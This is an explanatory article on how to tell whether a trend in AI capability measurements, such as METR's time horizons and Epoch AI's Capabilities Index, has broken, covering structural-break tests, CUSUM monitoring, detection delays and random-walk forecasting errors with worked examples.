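# Evidence that would show an AI progress trend is ending

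## What is an AI progress trend, and what would it mean for one to end?

An AI progress trend is a regular pattern in how some measurement of artificial intelligence changes over the years. The measurement might be the best score any system has reached on a set of tests, or the amount of computation companies use to build a system. When the measurements on a chart have stayed close to a line for long enough, forecasters extend the line to estimate what AI systems may be able to do in 2028 or 2030.

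They do this largely because the past rate of improvement is the most solid evidence they have. No theory yet predicts which tasks a system of a given size and cost can do. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, the AI Futures Project, which wrote the AI 2027 scenario of a runaway AI boom, has called one measure of this improvement "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs".

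The forecast then depends heavily on the rate holding. METR (2026), a research nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI systems, estimated that the length of task these systems can complete had doubled every 196 days since 2019. Fitting only the data from 2024 onward gave a doubling time of 89 days. The estimated task length for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, was 320 minutes. Two more years at the slower rate would raise that to about 70 hours, less than two working weeks. Two years at the faster rate would raise it to about 1,570 hours, or about nine months of full-time work. If progress returned to the slower rate and a forecaster kept using the faster one, the two-year forecast would be too high by a factor of 22.

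### Two series: the time horizon and the ECI

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced METR's time horizon measure. A model's 50% time horizon is how long skilled humans take to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. Its 80% horizon is shorter because it requires a higher success rate.

METR measures an AI model's time horizon with a suite of 228 tasks, Time Horizon 1.1, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each task has a program that marks the result as a success or a failure. To find how long a task takes humans, METR pays professionals to do it against the clock and averages the times of those who succeed. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that 29% of the tasks have no valid human time, so METR uses an expert's estimate for them. The model then attempts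 every task six times. METR fits a curve to the results that shows the chance of success falling as tasks get longer, and the time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

A model with a two-hour horizon usually finishes two-hour tasks much faster than a person would, so the horizon doesn't measure how long the model works unattended. Its chance of success also varies from one two-hour task to another, rather than being 50% on each. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon METR then put at about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

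METR's January 2026 table lists time horizons of about 4 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-4 (March 2023), 60 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025), 214 for GPT-5 (August 2025) and 320 for Claude Opus 4.5. In March 2026 METR corrected a fitting mistake that had affected these values. In May it added Claude Mythos Preview, warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable on its existing tasks. For the newest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026), METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, describes some capabilities as still growing exponentially.

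The other main series is the Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, from the research institute Epoch AI. It answers a practical problem with benchmarks, the fixed sets of test questions on which developers compare models. A weak model and a very weak model both score near 0% on a hard benchmark, and a strong model and a very strong one both score near 100% on an easy one. Most benchmarks therefore separate models for only a year or two. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, joined many of them into one scale with a single formula:

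score(m, b) = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b))

Here C_m is the capability of model m, D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b, and α_b sets how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. The function σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0% and 100%. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. Ho and colleagues put GPT-4 at a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65. On an imaginary benchmark with difficulty 2.5 and α of 3, the formula gives GPT-4 about 6% and GPT-5 about 61%. On the easy common-sense test WinoGrande, which has difficulty 0 and α of 1, it gives them 83% and 93%, so the two models are much harder to tell apart.

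In practice, Ho and colleagues worked backwards from scores to capabilities. They took 1,324 known scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks and used a computer to search for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduced them. Two models that share no benchmark can be compared through other models that took both sets of tests. Epoch AI then rescales the result so that the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. On that scale, Epoch AI puts OpenAI's o1-mini at 136.6 (September 2024), o1 at 142.7 (December 2024) and o3 at 147.1 (April 2025), and Google's Gemini 3 Pro at 154.0 (November 2025).

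METR usually draws its chart on a logarithmic axis, where each step upward multiplies the value by the same factor. Steady doubling makes a straight line on this axis, and a change in the doubling time bends the line. On an ordinary axis, GPT-4's four minutes and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's hour would both lie close to the bottom, and steady doubling would look like a sudden surge at the right-hand edge. The ECI doesn't need a logarithmic axis because its zero point is arbitrary. Differences between ECI scores are meaningful, but it makes no sense to ask whether one model has twice the ECI of another.

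The two kinds of straight line describe much the same growth. Ho and colleagues found that capability on their scale rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of the time horizon (R² = 0.85, where 1 would be a perfect fit). Their frontier rate of 0.55 units a year corresponds to a time horizon that grows 7.6-fold a year, or doubles about every four months. Steady gains in ECI points are therefore not a sign that exponential growth has stopped.

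Equal steps on either axis don't always mean equal amounts of progress, though. Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed METR's data and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks barely differ in difficulty for AI, so a jump from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than a jump from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, goes further and argues that no measure of AI has a scale on which one more unit always means the same amount of improvement. Nguyen and Fithian's finding suggests that he is at least partly right. If he is right, a claim about the speed of progress applies only to the series that was measured.

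### Inputs and results

Developers build a large language model in stages. In pretraining, the first and usually the largest stage, the model learns to predict each next piece of a vast body of text. In reinforcement learning, which comes later, the model attempts problems, something grades the attempts, and the training procedure makes successful kinds of attempt more likely. Reinforcement learning has brought large gains in coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answer, but it is harder to apply where success is vague or slow to confirm. OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini, released in September 2024, were the first reasoning models, which are trained with reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. That work uses computing power every time someone asks a question. This computing power is called inference compute, while the computing power used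 to make the model is called training compute.

Compute, data and money are inputs, and they can stop growing while results keep improving. Ho and colleagues estimated that better algorithms alone, with training compute held fixed, would still raise capability by around 0.3 units a year, a little over half of the 0.55 they measured in total. By that estimate, if training compute stopped growing, results would improve roughly half as fast. The estimate is loose (their range is 0.1 to 0.5), and it assumes that researchers would keep finding better algorithms at the same pace without more compute to test them on.

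The stages of training can also have separate trends. OpenAI has published the perplexity of its base models over time, according to *AI #197* (2026), an issue of Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, and a base model has only been pretrained, so this series tracks pretraining and excludes whatever reinforcement learning adds later.

### Six things that can happen to a line

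A hypothetical index starts at 100 and gains 6 points every six months through month 12. The table gives its readings for each case of what happens afterward.

| After month 12 | Month 0 | 6 | 12 | 18 | 24 | 30 | 36 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The trend continues | 100 | 106 | 112 | 118 | 124 | 130 | 136 |
| Slope change (growth halves) | 100 | 106 | 112 | 115 | 118 | 121 | 124 |
| Plateau | 100 | 106 | 112 | 112 | 112 | 112 | 112 |
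| Level shift (one-off loss of 6) | 100 | 106 | 112 | 112 | 118 | 124 | 130 |
| S-curve bend | 100 | 106 | 112 | 115 | 117 | 118 | 118 |
| Pause, then recovery | 100 | 106 | 112 | 112 | 121 | 130 | 136 |
| Measurement ceiling at 115 | 100 | 106 | 112 | 115 | 115 | 115 | 115 |

A trend break is a lasting change in the rate of growth. The slope change, the plateau and the S-curve bend are all trend breaks, but they affect forecasts very differently. After the slope change, the old line is 12 points too high at month 36 and further off every year after that, but a new line with half the slope would work. After the plateau, there is no growth left to extrapolate. The S-curve bend is hard to forecast because gains shrink gradually as the curve approaches a limit, here 118, and at month 18 it looks exactly like the halved slope.

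The level shift does not change the rate of progress, so everything the old line predicted still arrives, but always six months late. In the pause, the delay is temporary. With a measurement ceiling, the AI systems keep improving to 118, 124 and beyond, but the test has no questions hard enough to measure the improvement. METR's warning about horizons above 16 hours concerns this kind of limit.

At month 18, the plateau, the level shift and the pause all read 112, and the slope change, the S-curve bend and the measurement ceiling all read 115, so a forecaster with only one reading after the event cannot tell which row she is in. Real readings are also uncertain. Epoch AI's uncertainty interval for Gemini 3 Pro runs from 151.5 to 158.4, a range of close to 7 points, which is what the ECI frontier has lately gained in half a year. METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.5 runs from 170 to 729 minutes,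 a factor of 4.3, which is also about six months of growth at an 89-day doubling time. A single model that lands half a year behind the trend line is therefore weak evidence for any of these patterns.

Most analysts fit the trend to a frontier series, which includes only the models that set a new record on release. Such a series cannot fall, and it stays flat until another model beats the record, so this method produces pauses. GPT-4 led the ECI for longer than any other model, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), and anyone watching only the record during that time would have seen a plateau.

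A trend can also end by speeding up. Epoch AI dates a 90% acceleration in the ECI to April 2024 and a smaller one in METR's series to that October. In November 2026 METR reported that progress at Anthropic was already, very roughly, twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI models. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) notes that this estimate rests on scores on well-specified tests, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence its evaluators had found most informative. Outsiders cannot yet check whether the reported speedup is a slope change, a level shift or something milder.

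### Slower on one chart, faster on another

According to Epoch AI, the ECI frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, while models without reasoning have risen by 6. If the frontier's pace nearly doubled in 2024, it was rising by 7 or 8 points a year before then, and non-reasoning models have since improved about as fast as that or slightly slower. Someone in 2025 could therefore have cited Epoch AI's data to argue that progress had accelerated, or, by looking only at non-reasoning models, that it had slowed. Some of the gap probably exists because developers chose to focus on reasoning models, so the 6-point rate is a poor guide to how fast non-reasoning models could have improved.

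Time horizons show a similar split. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures them for models that must answer without writing out any reasoning (CoT stands for "chain of thought"). Across 43 benchmarks, GPT-5.5 has a 50% success rate on questions that take people about three minutes, and the no-CoT horizon has doubled roughly once a year since 2019. METR's time horizon has doubled about twice as fast over the same period, and faster still since 2024.

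The widest gap appears in work inside the companies. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared OpenAI's figures for its own research tasks with a benchmark-based estimate for September 2026, made by converting ECI scores into METR's units. At 80% success, the benchmark estimate was 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's central figure, which works out to about 12 minutes. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the extended METR trend implied. The factor of 133 deserves little weight, because the tasks differ and the conversion extends well past the range in which METR considered its task suite reliable. The difference in growth is more interesting, but four months is a short time to measure it.

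METR's November update also shows a gap between models' performance on checkable tasks and on tasks that call for judgment. When METR had models design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the evaluations useful, and models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results show how well the tested models performed, but METR will have to give the same tasks to later models to measure how quickly models are improving.

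## How do statistical tests find a break in a short series, and how long do they take?

If three record models in a row score below the earlier ECI trend line, growth may have slowed, or those three models may just be a little weak. Economists have long had the same problem with series such as labour productivity, and most of the tests that AI forecasters use come from economics. Hansen's *The New Econometrics of Structural Change* (2001) reviews these tests, using American manufacturing productivity as the example.

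The tests compare two descriptions of the same data. In one, a single straight line runs through the whole series. In the other, the line bends once:

y = a + b·t + d·max(0, t − c) + noise

Here y is the measurement (an ECI score, say, or the logarithm of a time horizon) and t is the date in years. The level at the start is a, the growth per year before the break is b, and the date of the break, or changepoint, is c. The term max(0, t − c) is zero until c and then equals the number of years since c, so d is the change in slope and growth after the break is b + d. If the ECI had been gaining 15 points a year, d = 0 would mean no change in that rate, d = −7.5 a halving, d = −15 a plateau and d = +15 a doubling. The noise term covers whatever puts a single model off the line, such as a lucky training run or a benchmark that happens to suit it.

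The two halves of this line meet at c, so the formula can't represent a level shift. If an analyst fits it to data with a one-off drop, the drop will look like slower growth. Adding a term that switches on at c fixes this, but the analyst must then estimate one more parameter from a handful of points.

### When the date is known

The simplest test dates from 1960 and carries the name of the economist Gregory Chow. It requires the analyst to know c in advance. She fits the straight line and adds up the squared misses, which gives SSR₀. She then fits the bent line and gets SSR₁, which can never be larger, because a line that is free to bend can always stay straight. The question is whether the improvement is bigger than luck would produce:

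F = (SSR₀ − SSR₁) / (SSR₁ / (n − 3))

Here n is the number of points, and 3 is the number of estimates (a, b and d). The denominator is roughly the size of a typical squared miss. With 20 points, no real break and independent normal errors, F exceeds 4.45 only 5% of the time. Because the bent line has one extra estimate, F equals the square of the ratio of d to its standard error (the typical size of the error in estimating d). F therefore exceeds 4.45 when d is more than about 2.1 standard errors from zero.

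The *estat sbknown* command in Stata, a widely used statistics package, tests a looser version in which every coefficient, the level as well as the slope, may change at the break. Casini and Perron (2018), in their survey *Structural Breaks in Time Series*, note that holding fixed the coefficients that don't change gives more precise estimates and more power to detect a break. That helps when the series has only 20 points, provided the level didn't change.

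The date being tested has to come from outside the series, such as the date of an export ban or a data centre's opening. A date chosen because the chart seems to bend there doesn't qualify, because whoever chose it has already searched the data by eye.

### When the analyst has to look for the date

Usually nobody knows the date of a break in advance, so one can compute F for every possible date and keep the largest value. *Testing and Estimating Structural Breaks in Time Series and Panel Data*, a 2021 guide to such tests in Stata, calls this statistic sup F. It is at least as high as F at any one date chosen beforehand, so judging it by the threshold for a single date raises the false-alarm rate. Ten independent tests, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, would produce at least one false alarm 40% of the time. Tests at neighbouring dates share most of their data, so the increase is smaller than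 that, but still large.

Searching for the break date requires a higher threshold to keep the same false-alarm rate. *Tests for Parameter Instability and Structural Change with Unknown Change Point* (Andrews, 2003) gives thresholds from 100,000 simulated repetitions. For one changing coefficient and a 5% false-alarm rate, the threshold is 3.79 when the date is fixed at the middle of the sample, 8.68 for a search over the middle 70%, and 9.71 for a search over the middle 90%. These correspond to 1.9, 2.9 and 3.1 standard errors. An analyst who searches the middle 70% but keeps the 3.79 threshold will get false alarms much more than 10% of the time, because the threshold for a 10% rate in that search is 7.12. These values are for long series without a time trend, so they are only a rough guide for a bend in a short trend line.

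It is safer to calculate a threshold for the specific series being tested. The analyst generates many artificial series from a line with no break, using errors resampled from the real data, and runs the whole search for a break on each one. The threshold is the F value that only 5% of the artificial series exceed. This procedure is called the bootstrap, and *Testing for multiple change-points in macroeconometrics* (2025) recommends it in all cases, even when published thresholds exist.

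The search usually skips both ends of the series. Hansen (2012), in *Structural Breaks*, advises leaving out the first and last 15% of observations, because a line fitted to two or three points can have almost any slope. On a four-year series with evenly spaced records, this rule excludes every date in the last seven months, so a forecaster can't use the standard test to check whether progress slowed in that period.

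A series may also bend more than once. A single-break test has trouble finding a slowdown if growth later returns to its old rate, because the first and third stretches look alike. The economists Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron developed a method for finding several breaks, which compares every way of dividing the series into segments of some minimum length and picks the one with the smallest total squared error. A series of 20 points has at most 210 possible segments, so a computer does this almost instantly. Their "double maximum" test checks for any breaks at all, up to a chosen maximum number, and a sequential test then checks whether one more break would significantly improve the fit. Casini and Perron recommend running the tests in that order, because the sequential test used alone can stop too early.

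Finding a break is easier than dating it. Casini and Perron report that when a break is small, the usual confidence intervals for its date are too narrow. A method by Graham Elliott and Ulrich Müller produces intervals with the right coverage, but they can span the whole sample. A report of a changepoint in a particular month should therefore include the range of months that fit nearly as well.

### Choosing between curves

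Many analysts skip the F test and score the competing curves instead. Two common scores are the Akaike information criterion (AIC) and the Bayesian information criterion (BIC):

AIC = n·ln(SSR/n) + 2k

BIC = n·ln(SSR/n) + k·ln(n)

The information criteria AIC and BIC score a curve on how closely it fits, with a penalty for each estimated parameter, and a lower score is better. The penalty is heavier in BIC once a series has eight or more points. A bent line with a searched date has two more parameters than a straight one, the change in slope and its date. With 20 points, the bent line gets the lower AIC if it cuts the sum of squared errors by more than 18%, and the lower BIC if it cuts it by more than 26%. To exceed Andrews's critical value of 8.68, it must cut the sum by about a third. So selection by BIC is weaker evidence of a break than passing a test corrected for the search. In simulations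 that Casini and Perron cite, the sequential tests also estimated the number of breaks more accurately than information criteria did.

Testing how well a curve predicts later data is stricter than testing how well it fits, because a curve that bends to fit an accident in the early data will predict the later data badly. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight curves on each of four measures of AI capability, from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date. Epoch AI fitted each curve to the early part of a series, measured its error in predicting the next six months, then added one observation and repeated the process to the end of the series. It then dropped observations one at a time to see whether the ranking changed, and treated any curve that beat the winner in at least 5% of these trials as a serious rival. On several measures,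 the winner had at least one serious rival.

Epoch AI calls this check approximate. Fitting a curve takes at least four or five data points, so a short series leaves few predictions to score. One of the four measures had only about a year of data from before reasoning models appeared, and Epoch AI warned of limited statistical power to detect a break there. A test may therefore find no break in a short series only because there is too little data.

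### Watching readings as they arrive

The tests so far are applied to a finished series. Other methods, which come from fields such as factory quality control, update with each new reading. The best known is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM. The analyst measures how far each new model falls short of the old line, in units of the usual scatter, and subtracts a small allowance, often 0.5. She adds the result to a running total that never drops below zero, and raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold such as 4. One bad model rarely triggers the alarm, but several mediocre ones in a row will. If the errors are independent and normal and the old line is exact, these settings give a false alarm less than once in 300 readings on average.

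The old trend line has to be fixed in advance. Casini and Perron warn that when a CUSUM-type test is run retrospectively over a whole series, a large break can inflate the estimate of ordinary scatter, which makes the break harder to detect. In the worst cases, the test becomes less likely to find a break as the break gets larger.

Bayesian changepoint detection assigns a probability to each possible length of time since the last break. Each new reading raises the probability of the lengths that predicted it well and lowers the rest. The output is easy to use (for example, "a 30% chance that the trend changed within the last four releases"), but the analyst must first state how often she expects breaks. In a series with 20 readings, that assumption can affect the result as much as the data do.

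### How long a halving takes to show

The following example is illustrative, with round numbers. The ECI has been rising by 15 points a year and its slope halves to 7.5 on a known day, so d = −7.5. Individual models scatter around the line by 1.5 points, and a record model appears every seven weeks. The forecaster also knows the old line exactly. Under those generous conditions the standard error of d is

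SE(d) = σ / √(Σ(tᵢ − c)²)

where σ is the scatter and tᵢ − c is the time from the break to each later release, in years. Late releases count for most, because the gap between the old and new lines keeps widening and the times enter as squares. Three releases, at 7, 14 and 21 weeks, give a standard error of 2.98 points a year, and the true change of 7.5 is then 2.5 standard errors. A fourth release cuts the standard error to 2.03 and lifts the ratio to 3.7.

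With the usual threshold of about two standard errors, the chance of detecting the halving is 71% after three releases and 96% after four. The forecaster waits five to six and a half months even though she is given the break date and knows the history perfectly.

The wait is longer when the forecaster lacks some of that knowledge. Each entry in the table is the true change divided by its standard error. In the fourth column, the forecaster knows the break date but estimates the old line from twelve earlier records. In the fifth, she knows the old line, but neighbouring models' errors have a correlation of 0.5.

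| Records since the break | Weeks | Old line known | Old line estimated | Errors correlated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 14 | 1.5 | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| 3 | 21 | 2.5 | 1.7 | 1.9 |
| 4 | 28 | 3.7 | 2.3 | 2.7 |
| 5 | 35 | 5.0 | 2.8 | 3.5 |
| 6 | 42 | 6.4 | 3.3 | 4.4 |
| 7 | 49 | 8.0 | 3.8 | 5.3 |

Having to estimate the old line delays detection the most. If the earlier slope might have been 13 rather than 15, part of the apparent shortfall may come from error in the estimated slope. Reaching the same certainty then takes seven releases instead of four. Not knowing the date of the break also raises the detection threshold, to roughly 2.9 standard errors on Andrews's figures. A forecaster with an estimated line and an unknown break date would need about seven releases, or eleven months, for a four-in-five chance of detection, before allowing for correlated errors.

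Errors are likely to be correlated in practice because successive models from one company share data and methods, and the ECI scores them on overlapping sets of benchmarks. If one model falls below the trend line, the next probably will too, so three low readings carry less information than three independent ones. Casini and Perron report that strong correlation also makes the tests find a break too often when nothing has changed.

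After a slowdown, evidence also arrives more slowly. At 15 points a year, the frontier gains about two points in seven weeks, and at 7.5 points a year the same gain takes fourteen weeks. If records arrive half as often, then 21 weeks after the break there is one new record instead of three, and the ratio is 1.3 instead of 2.5. The records also make the trend look better than it is, because a model with an unlucky score never enters the frontier series. If a company released a model every seven weeks, with independent errors, each model would beat the one before it 83% of the time at the old slope and 68% of the time at the new one. Counting every major release, including those that don't set a record, recovers some of the missing evidence.

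For quick estimates, the sum in the formula can be approximated to give the waiting time itself:

T ≈ (3z²σ² / (r·d²))^(1/3)

Here z is the number of standard errors required, and r is the number of releases a year. Because of the cube root, halving the size of the break or doubling the scatter makes the wait about 1.6 times as long, while halving the release rate makes it 1.26 times as long. A forecaster therefore gains more from better measurement than from more frequent releases.

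Economists have run into these delays with real data. *Current Trends in the Analysis of Canadian Productivity Growth* describes the evidence for a slowdown in Canadian labour productivity since 1990 as mixed, with conclusions that changed considerably from year to year as statisticians revised the data and added new observations. AI series also undergo revisions, such as METR's correction in March 2026, and a revision that lowers the latest few values looks like the start of a slowdown.

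### Testing the tests on artificial data

Ho and colleagues tested how quickly their capability scale would reveal a change in the pace of progress. Real AI history contains too few breaks for this, so they simulated histories in which capability rose at about the real rate of 0.55 units a year and then accelerated on a date they chose, such as the start of 2027. Benchmarks became harder at a steady rate throughout. Each simulated model took a random quarter of the benchmarks, and Ho and colleagues discarded scores close to 0% or 100%. They then estimated capability from the remaining scores, as they do for real models.

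The detection rule fitted a line with one bend, at a date chosen by computer, to the frontier models and divided the slope after the bend by the slope before it. A ratio above a threshold counted as an acceleration. The tests covered accelerations of two, four and eight times, noise from half to four times a baseline level, and histories in which either all models or only a quarter of them sped up.

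With baseline noise and every model accelerating, the rule detected a doubling within two to three months. Noise affected detection time far more than the size of the acceleration did. Detection took 4.1 times as long on average at the highest noise level as at the lowest. It was 27% faster when all models accelerated than when a quarter did.

This speed came with many false alarms. On histories with no acceleration, the rule still declared one 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the length of the observation window. The rule uses only the ratio of slopes and doesn't account for how uncertain each slope is. In the worked example above, the standard error of a slope change is 11 points per year after one release and 5 after two, so a search that can place the bend near the end of the series will often find a steep new slope by chance. Ho and colleagues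 call their method "fairly *ad hoc*" and suggest using it to flag cases for further investigation. A test held to a 5% false-alarm rate would need longer than two to three months.

Ho and colleagues simulated only accelerations, and their result applies only partly to slowdowns. For a straight line with independent errors, a fall in slope is as easy to detect as a rise of the same size. But a doubling of pace changes the slope by 0.55 units a year and a halving changes it by only 0.275, so a slowdown would have to be a complete plateau to be as easy to detect as a doubling. One of their example settings for noise, 0.05 units, is about 1.2 points on the ECI scale. With that much scatter, a new record every seven weeks and a known old line, a doubling passes two standard errors at the second release after the break and a halving at the third.

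A speedup also shows at the frontier more readily than a slowdown. If a quarter of models speed up, they soon set all the records, but if a quarter slow down, the rest keep setting records and the frontier barely changes. A slowdown has to affect all the leading developers before a frontier series shows it clearly. The simulations also contained 40 to 120 models a year in total, with errors drawn independently. Two to three months is therefore best read as a lower limit on the time needed to detect a slowdown.

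### When a shortfall is never made up

Everything so far assumes that models scatter around a fixed line. If one model lands three points low, the next should land back on the line, because the weak one has no effect on it. There is another way to think about noise, in which each model starts from where the last one finished:

Fixed line: yₜ = y₀ + μt + eₜ

Random walk with drift: yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + μ + nₜ

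The average growth per step is μ in both. In the random walk, the shock nₜ becomes part of every later value. If a model lands three points low, the best forecast for every future model drops by three points, with growth expected to continue at the old rate. Each shock is in effect a small level shift. A run of negative shocks looks like a slope change on a chart, even though μ hasn't changed.

The choice between these descriptions greatly affects how long a break takes to detect. If the ECI slope halves as before, with shocks of 1.5 points per release, the forecaster is averaging n independent gains over n releases. Her certainty therefore grows with the square root of n, whereas around a fixed line it grew roughly with n to the power 1.5. After four releases the ratio is 1.3 rather than 3.7, and reaching 3.7 takes 30 releases, about four years.

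The confusion also produces false alarms. Suppose the series is a random walk with those shocks and its growth rate hasn't changed. An analyst who assumes a fixed line with a scatter of 1.5 points and tests for a bend after four releases will still find one about half the time.

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, tested the random-walk description on the costs of technologies ranging from transistors and solar panels to beer. They started with 66 and kept the 53 whose costs had fallen by a statistically significant amount. For each one they pretended to stand at some past date, estimated the average yearly change from the previous five changes, extended it forward and compared the forecast with what happened. This produced 6,391 forecasts of up to 20 years ahead. If costs follow a random walk, the expected squared error, in units of the estimated size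 of the yearly shocks, is

Ξ(τ) = ((m − 1)/(m − 3)) × (τ + τ²/m)

The forecast is for τ steps ahead and uses m past changes. The term τ comes from future shocks, which add up even if the forecaster knows the trend exactly. The term τ²/m comes from error in the estimated trend, which grows with distance and shrinks with more history. The fraction in front allows for not knowing the size of the shocks. With five past changes, the typical error is about 1.5 times the size of a typical shock one step ahead and 4.5 times five steps ahead.

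Errors in the real data grew with how far ahead the forecast looked, much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large. Farmer and Lafond matched them by assuming that part of each year's shock carries over into the next. A carry-over of 0.63 fit best. Direct estimates from the individual series averaged only 0.25, which their tests rejected as too low. They attribute the disagreement partly to short series, so 0.63 is more an adjustment that gives forecasts realistic error sizes than a measured property of any technology.

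A hypothetical ECI forecast shows how wide this makes the range. With twelve past changes and shocks of 1.5 points, the typical error seven releases ahead is 5.5 points. It would be about 7.3 points if AI scores had the carry-over that Farmer and Lafond found for costs. If the slope halved, the index would be 7.1 points below the old forecast after those seven releases, or almost a year. That shortfall is about as large as an ordinary forecasting error.

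Farmer and Lafond found that extrapolating past trends gave useful forecasts even though several of their 53 technologies had clear breaks. The forecasts improved with more history, up to 16 past changes, the most they tried. This suggests that a long average usually predicts better than the most recent few years. They found no significant bias in forecasts of up to 11 years. At longer horizons, progress tended to be a little slower than predicted, although few technologies had series long enough to test this.

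Technologies that improved faster were also noisier. On the fitted line, a technology whose cost falls by 0.5 a year in natural logarithms (about 39%) has yearly shocks of about 0.4. If its cost fell at half that rate for a year, the shortfall would be 0.25, well below the size of an ordinary shock.

Forecasting from cumulative production instead of time, an approach known as Wright's law, doesn't remove the problem. A follow-up, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), compared the two methods and found that when one missed badly, the other usually missed in the same direction and by a similar amount.

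Farmer and Lafond studied yearly costs. AI capability scores differ in at least one way that favours the fixed line, because part of the scatter in the ECI or a time horizon is measurement error, which doesn't carry over to the next model. The gain from a better training method does carry over to every later model, and the delay from a failed training run may too. Real AI series probably contain both kinds of noise. Statisticians have tests for telling them apart, but Farmer and Lafond judged most of their series, often only 15 or 20 points long, much too short for those tests to work. AI frontier series are hardly longer.

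Some tests for a change in slope work whether the noise is scatter around a fixed line or a series of permanent shocks. David Harvey and colleagues compute one statistic from the levels and another from the step-by-step changes, then weight them by which kind of noise fits the data better. Perron and Tomoyoshi Yabu instead estimate how persistent the shocks are and treat them as permanent when the estimate is close enough to permanence. Casini and Perron judge the second method more powerful overall, though Perron helped devise it. Epoch AI's comparison of eight curves used ordinary least squares, which gives every reading equal weight and suits scatter around a fixed curve. A forecaster with 20 records can run both kinds of test, and should say so if a break appears only under the fixed-line assumption.

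## What breaks have been found in AI progress so far?

Analysts have reported accelerations in three AI series: the ECI frontier in April 2024, METR's time horizon in October 2024, and the scores of Anthropic's models from October 2025. These breaks need the same scrutiny as a claimed slowdown, because a person looking for a bend is as likely to find an upward one by chance as a downward one.

### The ECI frontier in April 2024

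According to Epoch AI, the best ECI score has risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024, 90% faster than the rate of about 8 points a year over the previous two years. The table shows Epoch AI's scores and uncertainty intervals for the main models that set a record. GPT-5 has no interval because it is one of the two models used to set the scale.

| Record model | Released | ECI | Interval |
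|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | March 2022 | 118.6 | 104.3–122.2 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 | 114.6–132.7 |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 126.6 | 118.3–131.0 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | April 2024 | 127.3 | 116.7–129.5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | May 2024 | 132.3 | 125.2–134.0 |
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 136.4 | 130.8–138.0 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.3 | 139.9–143.8 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 146.8 | 143.9–148.9 |
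| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | none |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 154.0 | 151.5–158.4 |

The record rose by less than one point in the year between GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, but by almost 27 points in the 19 months after GPT-4 Turbo, or about 16.6 points a year.

The size of the speed-up is much less certain, because it depends on where the earlier period starts. From GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 Turbo, the record rose by 4.2 points a year, so the pace afterwards was four times as fast. If the earlier period starts three months sooner, with Google's GLaM (109.0 in December 2021), its rate is 7.8 points a year and the pace only doubled. Epoch AI's interval for GLaM runs from 89 to 116. Fitting a line is less crude than comparing endpoints, but the oldest points strongly affect a fitted line too.

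The April 2024 date for the break is also uncertain. Epoch AI links the acceleration to reasoning models, but the first one came out five months later. Gemini 1.5 Pro, which wasn't a reasoning model, had already raised the record by several points in May. Some of the gap could also come from fitting the trend with two line segments that must meet. If scores really jumped in September 2024 and then grew faster, such a line can't show the jump, so it bends too early, by the size of the jump divided by the change in slope. A jump of 3 points and a slope change of 7 points a year would move the bend back 3/7 of a year, from September to April.

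### METR's time horizon

Epoch AI estimates a smaller acceleration, 40%, in METR's series and dates it to October 2024. METR fits separate doubling times to models released since different years, and in January 2026 these were:

| Models included | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold |

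The trend in the most recent window is 2.2 times as fast as in the longest one and 1.5 times as fast as in the middle one, the latter being close to Epoch AI's 40%. The longer windows also include the fast recent years, so these ratios don't compare the pace before the break with the pace after it. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on METR's January update, gives separate rates for the two periods, with growth of about threefold a year before 2024 and tenfold a year since. Those rates correspond to doubling every seven and a half months and every three and a half months.

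Shorter windows quickly stop being useful. The time horizon doubled every 89 days between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-5, then every 188 days between GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. The first pair suggests that the fast trend was continuing and the second that the old pace had returned, although both fall within the same nine months. Neither conclusion is justified, because the estimate for Opus 4.5 alone has an uncertainty factor of 4.3.

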